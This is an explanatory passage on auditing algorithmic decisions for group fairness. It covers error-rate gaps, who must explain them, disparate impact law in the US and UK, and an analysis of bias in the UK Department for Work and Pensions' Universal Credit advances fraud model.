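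Closing a gap in recall may not help the group with lower recall. If each calibrated score in the section on case mix is an applicant's chance of repaying a loan, lowering group B's cutoff to 0.4 brings its recall close to group A's, but 180 of the 300 extra borrowers default. If a default damages a person's credit for years, group B could end up worse off. The bank could instead reject group A's applicants with scores of 0.6. Group A's recall would then fall from 83% to 53%, close to group B's original 50%, but nobody in group B would benefit.

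An error rate can improve while a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose a court detains 40 of 100 safe defendants from group B. Police then arrest another 100 safe people from group B for trivial offences, and the court releases them all. The share of safe defendants from group B whom the court detains falls from 40% to 20%, although the court still detains the same 40 people.

These are good reasons not to make equal error rates a target, but weaker reasons to ignore a gap, especially in fields such as asylum, where auditors cannot compare people of equal risk instead.

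### The case for making the institution explain

On one view, a gap should oblige the institution to find the cause, because it has the files, staff and money to do so. Anyone can think of an innocent explanation for a gap, and if an untested explanation were enough to dismiss the evidence, no statistical audit could succeed against an institution that kept its files closed.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that people who challenge AI systems often bear the burden of proof, even though they usually have fewer resources and less expertise than the organisation they accuse, and know less about the system.

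Requiring offices to explain a gap can also produce evidence. Suppose that 70% of the offices whose gap has an innocent cause can demonstrate it when required to investigate, and that 20% of the discriminating offices can convince the auditor with a false explanation. Of the 48 offices with the gap, about 13 discriminating offices and 10 others will fail to explain it. The chance that an office discriminates is 57% if it fails to explain the gap, up from 33% among all 48. These figures are invented, but failing to explain the gap will raise the chance whenever innocent offices are more likely than discriminating ones to give a convincing explanation.

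Sceptics can reply that an institution with many groups and many metrics will always have some large gaps, as the simulations by Lum and colleagues showed, so it could spend its whole budget explaining gaps that arose by chance. It might also use a quota to hide a gap and avoid an inquiry. A duty to explain gaps should therefore apply only to those that are large, statistically reliable and chosen for testing in advance. Some institutions will be unable to explain a gap because they kept no record of their hearings, which is a reason to start recording them.

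### When the explanation is also unjust

A gap can be unfair even when it has a correct explanation. Suppose officials apply the same standard to everyone, but group B's claims fail more often because its members live where the government closed the legal aid offices. Case mix explains the gap and the officials did nothing wrong, but the government still treated group B unfairly.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the fairness textbook discussed earlier, gives a commercial example in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He writes that in 2016 Amazon chose the neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery on the basis of cost and efficiency. An investigation found that the share of black residents the service reached was less than half the share of white residents. Narayanan suspects that segregation, income differences and shopping patterns produced the gap, and he considers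 it unjust for Amazon to perpetuate those inequalities. An auditor who controlled for the expected profit from each neighbourhood might find no gap.

People who distrust error rates can accept that the history was unjust and still object to lowering the standards for decisions to make up for it. Lending to people who will default does not compensate them for unequal schools, and money for lawyers would help asylum claimants more than a lower standard of proof. But the bank or tribunal may be the only institution able to act soon, and each new refusal can add to the disadvantage.

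A measure can leave this dispute open. For example, the bail study by Arnold and colleagues took the difference in risk between groups as given. Narayanan doubts that scholars can settle how much inequality an institution must correct, and thinks the public should decide through democratic politics.

### An experiment on how people judge gaps

Tong and colleagues tested whether information about the possible cause of a gap affects how fair people think it is. They ran an online survey between November 2023 and January 2024 about an imaginary hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each race had its own model, and the 28 questions covered every combination of seven accuracy scenarios and four scenarios for the amount of training data from each race.

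For each question, participants rated the fairness of three joint models from 1 to 7. For example, if separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, the options were:

- 88% for both races;
- 83% for both races;
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish. The researchers excluded others who answered too quickly, inconsistently or with almost no variation, and analysed the remaining 85.

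When participants saw no separate accuracy figures, they rated the first option as significantly fairer than the other two. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred both options with equal accuracy to the unequal one. But when the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the option that kept the difference. That rating was significantly higher than the one for equalising accuracy at the average, but its lead over the option that gave both races the higher accuracy was less certain, with a p-value below 0.1 in three of four comparisons.

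The amount of training data for each race also affected participants' ratings. They rated the unequal option significantly higher in most comparisons when the race with more data had the less accurate model, but rated no option significantly higher than the others when that race had the more accurate model. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants found a gap more acceptable when a shortage of data could not explain it, because the task itself might then be harder for the race with the less accurate model.

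Participants tended to rate 88% accuracy for both races as less fair than 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, even though the first option helps Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. Participants might also have doubted that the better model was possible.

The experiment provides little evidence about differences in risk. The researchers showed participants differences in accuracy because they thought cancer rates would be confusing. The wording was also ambiguous, because a model that "accurately identifies cancer" 88% of the time could have 88% accuracy or 88% recall. Most participants were young and had some knowledge of machine learning. Tong and colleagues conclude that people judge parity unfair when the differences behind a gap are legitimate, but nobody told the participants that they were. The results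 do suggest that people want to know the cause of a gap before they judge it, which is a reason to make institutions explain their gaps.

### Is fairness the wrong question?

Narayanan argues that the debate focuses too much on the statistical properties of algorithms. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he says, it would still be debatable whether a court may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed.

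He makes the same point about software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same person a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored people at random would pass any test of equal recall, even though it would be a bad way to choose employees.

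Statistics about an algorithm may also be a poor guide to what happens when people use it. Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than black defendants after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded by relaxing bail more than judges in racially mixed urban counties. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

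He would rather study the whole institution, including its goals, its staff and whether people can appeal its decisions. He blames a lack of procedural protections for many of the worst cases, such as the Dutch scandal in which an automated system wrongly accused people of benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

Defenders of statistical audits can fairly reply that a person who appeals sees one file, and that only a comparison of many files can show that officials refuse one group more often. The Dutch case also involved discrimination, since the country's data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. Narayanan himself credits public scrutiny of bias with some successes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that disadvantaged women. He and his textbook co-authors have also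 defended error rates as a diagnostic of possible discrimination, though not as a constraint that a system must satisfy.

His objection that this is a category error applies to any audit that judges a tribunal by a model's recall, measured against the record. It applies much less to a comparison of how officials treated similar claims, because that comparison describes the institution's own decisions.

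### How the law divides the burden

American employment law treats a gap as a reason for the employer to answer, without treating it as proof of a violation. Cen and colleagues describe three steps in a disparate impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act:

1. The claimant shows that a neutral practice produces systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
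3. The claimant proves that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that served the same need.

In *Griggs*, the employer lost at the second step because the diploma it required had little to do with the job. If an employer succeeds at that step, the claimant loses unless they can show a less discriminatory alternative.

The usual rule of thumb for the first step is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule does not account for merit. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are qualified, and the employer hires exactly those people. Its recall, the share of qualified applicants it hires, is 100% in both groups, but it must justify its practice because group B's selection rate is half of group A's. If instead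 40 applicants in group A and 80 in group B are qualified, and the employer hires 40 qualified people from each, it passes the four-fifths test because the selection rates are equal, even though its recall is 100% in group A and 50% in group B.

American courts come closest to measuring recall when they compare only qualified people. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said the proper comparison was between a district's teachers and the qualified teachers in the local labour market. The selection rate among qualified applicants is recall measured against merit, if the qualifications are the right ones.

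The third step is difficult when the practice is a large AI model, because finding an alternative seems to require training one. Cen and colleagues propose that the claimant instead train as few as seven small models, use them to fit a curve relating prediction error to the gap in selection rates, and extrapolate to a model of the employer's size. If the employer's model is far from the curve, a less discriminatory one with similar performance probably exists. The employer would still have to supply a small sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used. Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data. Another problem is that if the labels are past hiring decisions, a fairer model may appear to perform worse simply because it disagrees with unfair decisions.

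The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional disparate impact by recipients of federal money. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers.

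European law requires more of the institution. Under EU directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the institution cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The claimant does not have to find an alternative to the rule or practice. Courts commonly compare the shares of each group that pass or fail, with no fixed threshold like four-fifths.

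In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed less often than others, for reasons nobody knew. The court held that the claimants did not need to prove why the gap existed. The employer could still try to justify the test, or show that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. This is close to the view that an institution should have to explain a gap, although the institution can also win by justifying the practice without knowing why it produces the gap.

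None of these legal tests requires equal recall.

### Britain's benefit-fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and an advance is an early payment to someone waiting for their first regular one. The model flags requests it rates as high risk, and a member of staff decides whether to pay.

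DWP was slow to publish its checks for bias. It first reported that a fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns" but did not release the results, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an analysis from February 2024, released under freedom of information law, had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says DWP promised to publish its analysis after Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the department.

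The resulting report, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, it gives two ratios relative to a comparison group. The first compares how often the model flagged requests. The second compares how often staff refused the flagged requests. DWP counts these refusals as correct referrals, so the second ratio compares precision, with the staff's decision as the label.

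| Group | Comparison group | Flagged by the model | Refused by staff after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
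| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one with a ratio of 0.97. DWP adapts the four-fifths rule and calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. DWP advises caution about the oldest group, which made only 0.1% of the requests.

DWP explains the gaps by saying that fraud is not spread evenly across types of claim, and that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests can resemble those of honest people in a particular group. It treats a result as good if the two ratios point the same way. By that standard, the results were good for couples, people with an illness and claimants under 35, but inconsistent for nationality and for people over 45. DWP decided to retrain the model because of the inconsistent results, but it still found "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the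 model in use.

This standard is strange because it conflicts with Becker's outcome test, under which staff should refuse flagged requests equally often in every group, however often the model flags each one. Staff refused couples' flagged requests only about a quarter as often as single people's, so the model may have flagged couples on weaker grounds. DWP counted the lower refusal rate as a good result because the model also flagged couples less often.

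The robust test of Gaebler and Goel gives a clearer result. It indicates discrimination when a group is flagged more often and has a lower success rate, as is the case for all three groups over 45. It is inconclusive for couples, people with an illness, and non-UK nationals, whose flagged requests staff refused about as often as those of UK nationals. These results assume that staff refusals identify fraud correctly and that the test's condition on the distribution of risk holds.

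### Does the evidence support DWP's explanation?

The figures suggest that more fraud does not explain the extra flags for people over 45, because staff refused far fewer of their flagged requests than of other people's. DWP accepts that the model was not working as well as expected for these groups.

A higher fraud rate among non-UK nationals could explain the nationality gap, but this is unproven because DWP published no fraud rate for either group. Requests that the model flagged and staff refused were 2.2 times as common among non-UK nationals (the product of the two ratios, 2.27 × 0.97). If fraud was also 2.2 times as common among them, the model caught the same share of fraud in both groups. If fraud was equally common in both groups, the model caught 2.2 times as large a share of the fraud by non-UK nationals.

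The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) may not have reliable fraud rates for each group. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the committee, the department's most senior official wrote that DWP has no formal random programme to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025). But staff review a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, to monitor missed fraud. With a large enough sample, DWP could estimate the fraud rate and the model's recall for each group. It used the sample to report only that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection.

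The published figures put a rough upper limit on the model's overall recall, the share of fraudulent requests that it flags. The model flagged requests from people aged 66 or over at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. Even if it flagged every request from the older group, it flagged only about 2% of those from the younger one. People aged 35 to 44 are the largest age group, and the ratios for the other ages imply that the model flagged at most about 4% of all requests. Recall equals this share multiplied by 2.9, so it was at most about 12%, if the random sample represents all requests and staff refusals match fraud. The model would then have missed at least about 88% of fraudulent requests, and how that share varied by group is unknown.

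Staff decisions may also be biased. Suppose the model flags 100 requests from UK nationals, 30 of them fraudulent, and 100 from non-UK nationals, 15 of them fraudulent. If staff refuse all the fraudulent requests and also 15 honest ones from non-UK nationals whose documents are hard to verify, the refusal rate is 30% in both groups. DWP does not tell staff that the model flagged a request, which should stop them from deferring to the model but would not correct their own prejudice. If DWP retrains the model on staff refusals, the model could also learn that prejudice.

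The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified information and accepted DWP's assurance that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is evidence against direct discrimination, but it does not explain the 2.27 ratio, because other features can correlate with nationality.

DWP also wrongly says, when describing the ratio, that nationality "is not a protected characteristic" under the Equality Act, but section 9 defines race to include nationality. Age was the only characteristic DWP analysed as protected, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. The analysis therefore has no results for sex or ethnicity. Its illness question also does not match the legal definition of disability.

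*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". The nationality figures do not prove that, but they do not support DWP's reassurance either. It rests mostly on safeguards, including human decisions and a median delay of only one day for flagged requests that staff later approved. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took or how many honest people staff refused.

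If a court required DWP to justify the disparity, the model's benefits would matter. Schofield wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024 to 2025 alone. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* suggests that the nationality disparity may also need to be weighed against the savings. This comparison is close to Narayanan's question of whether an institution should use such a tool at all.

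In October 2026, a Member of Parliament asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures for any group. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model, to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. If staff also review a large random sample of existing claims, without knowing which ones the model chose, DWP will be able to compare how often the model misses errors in each group.
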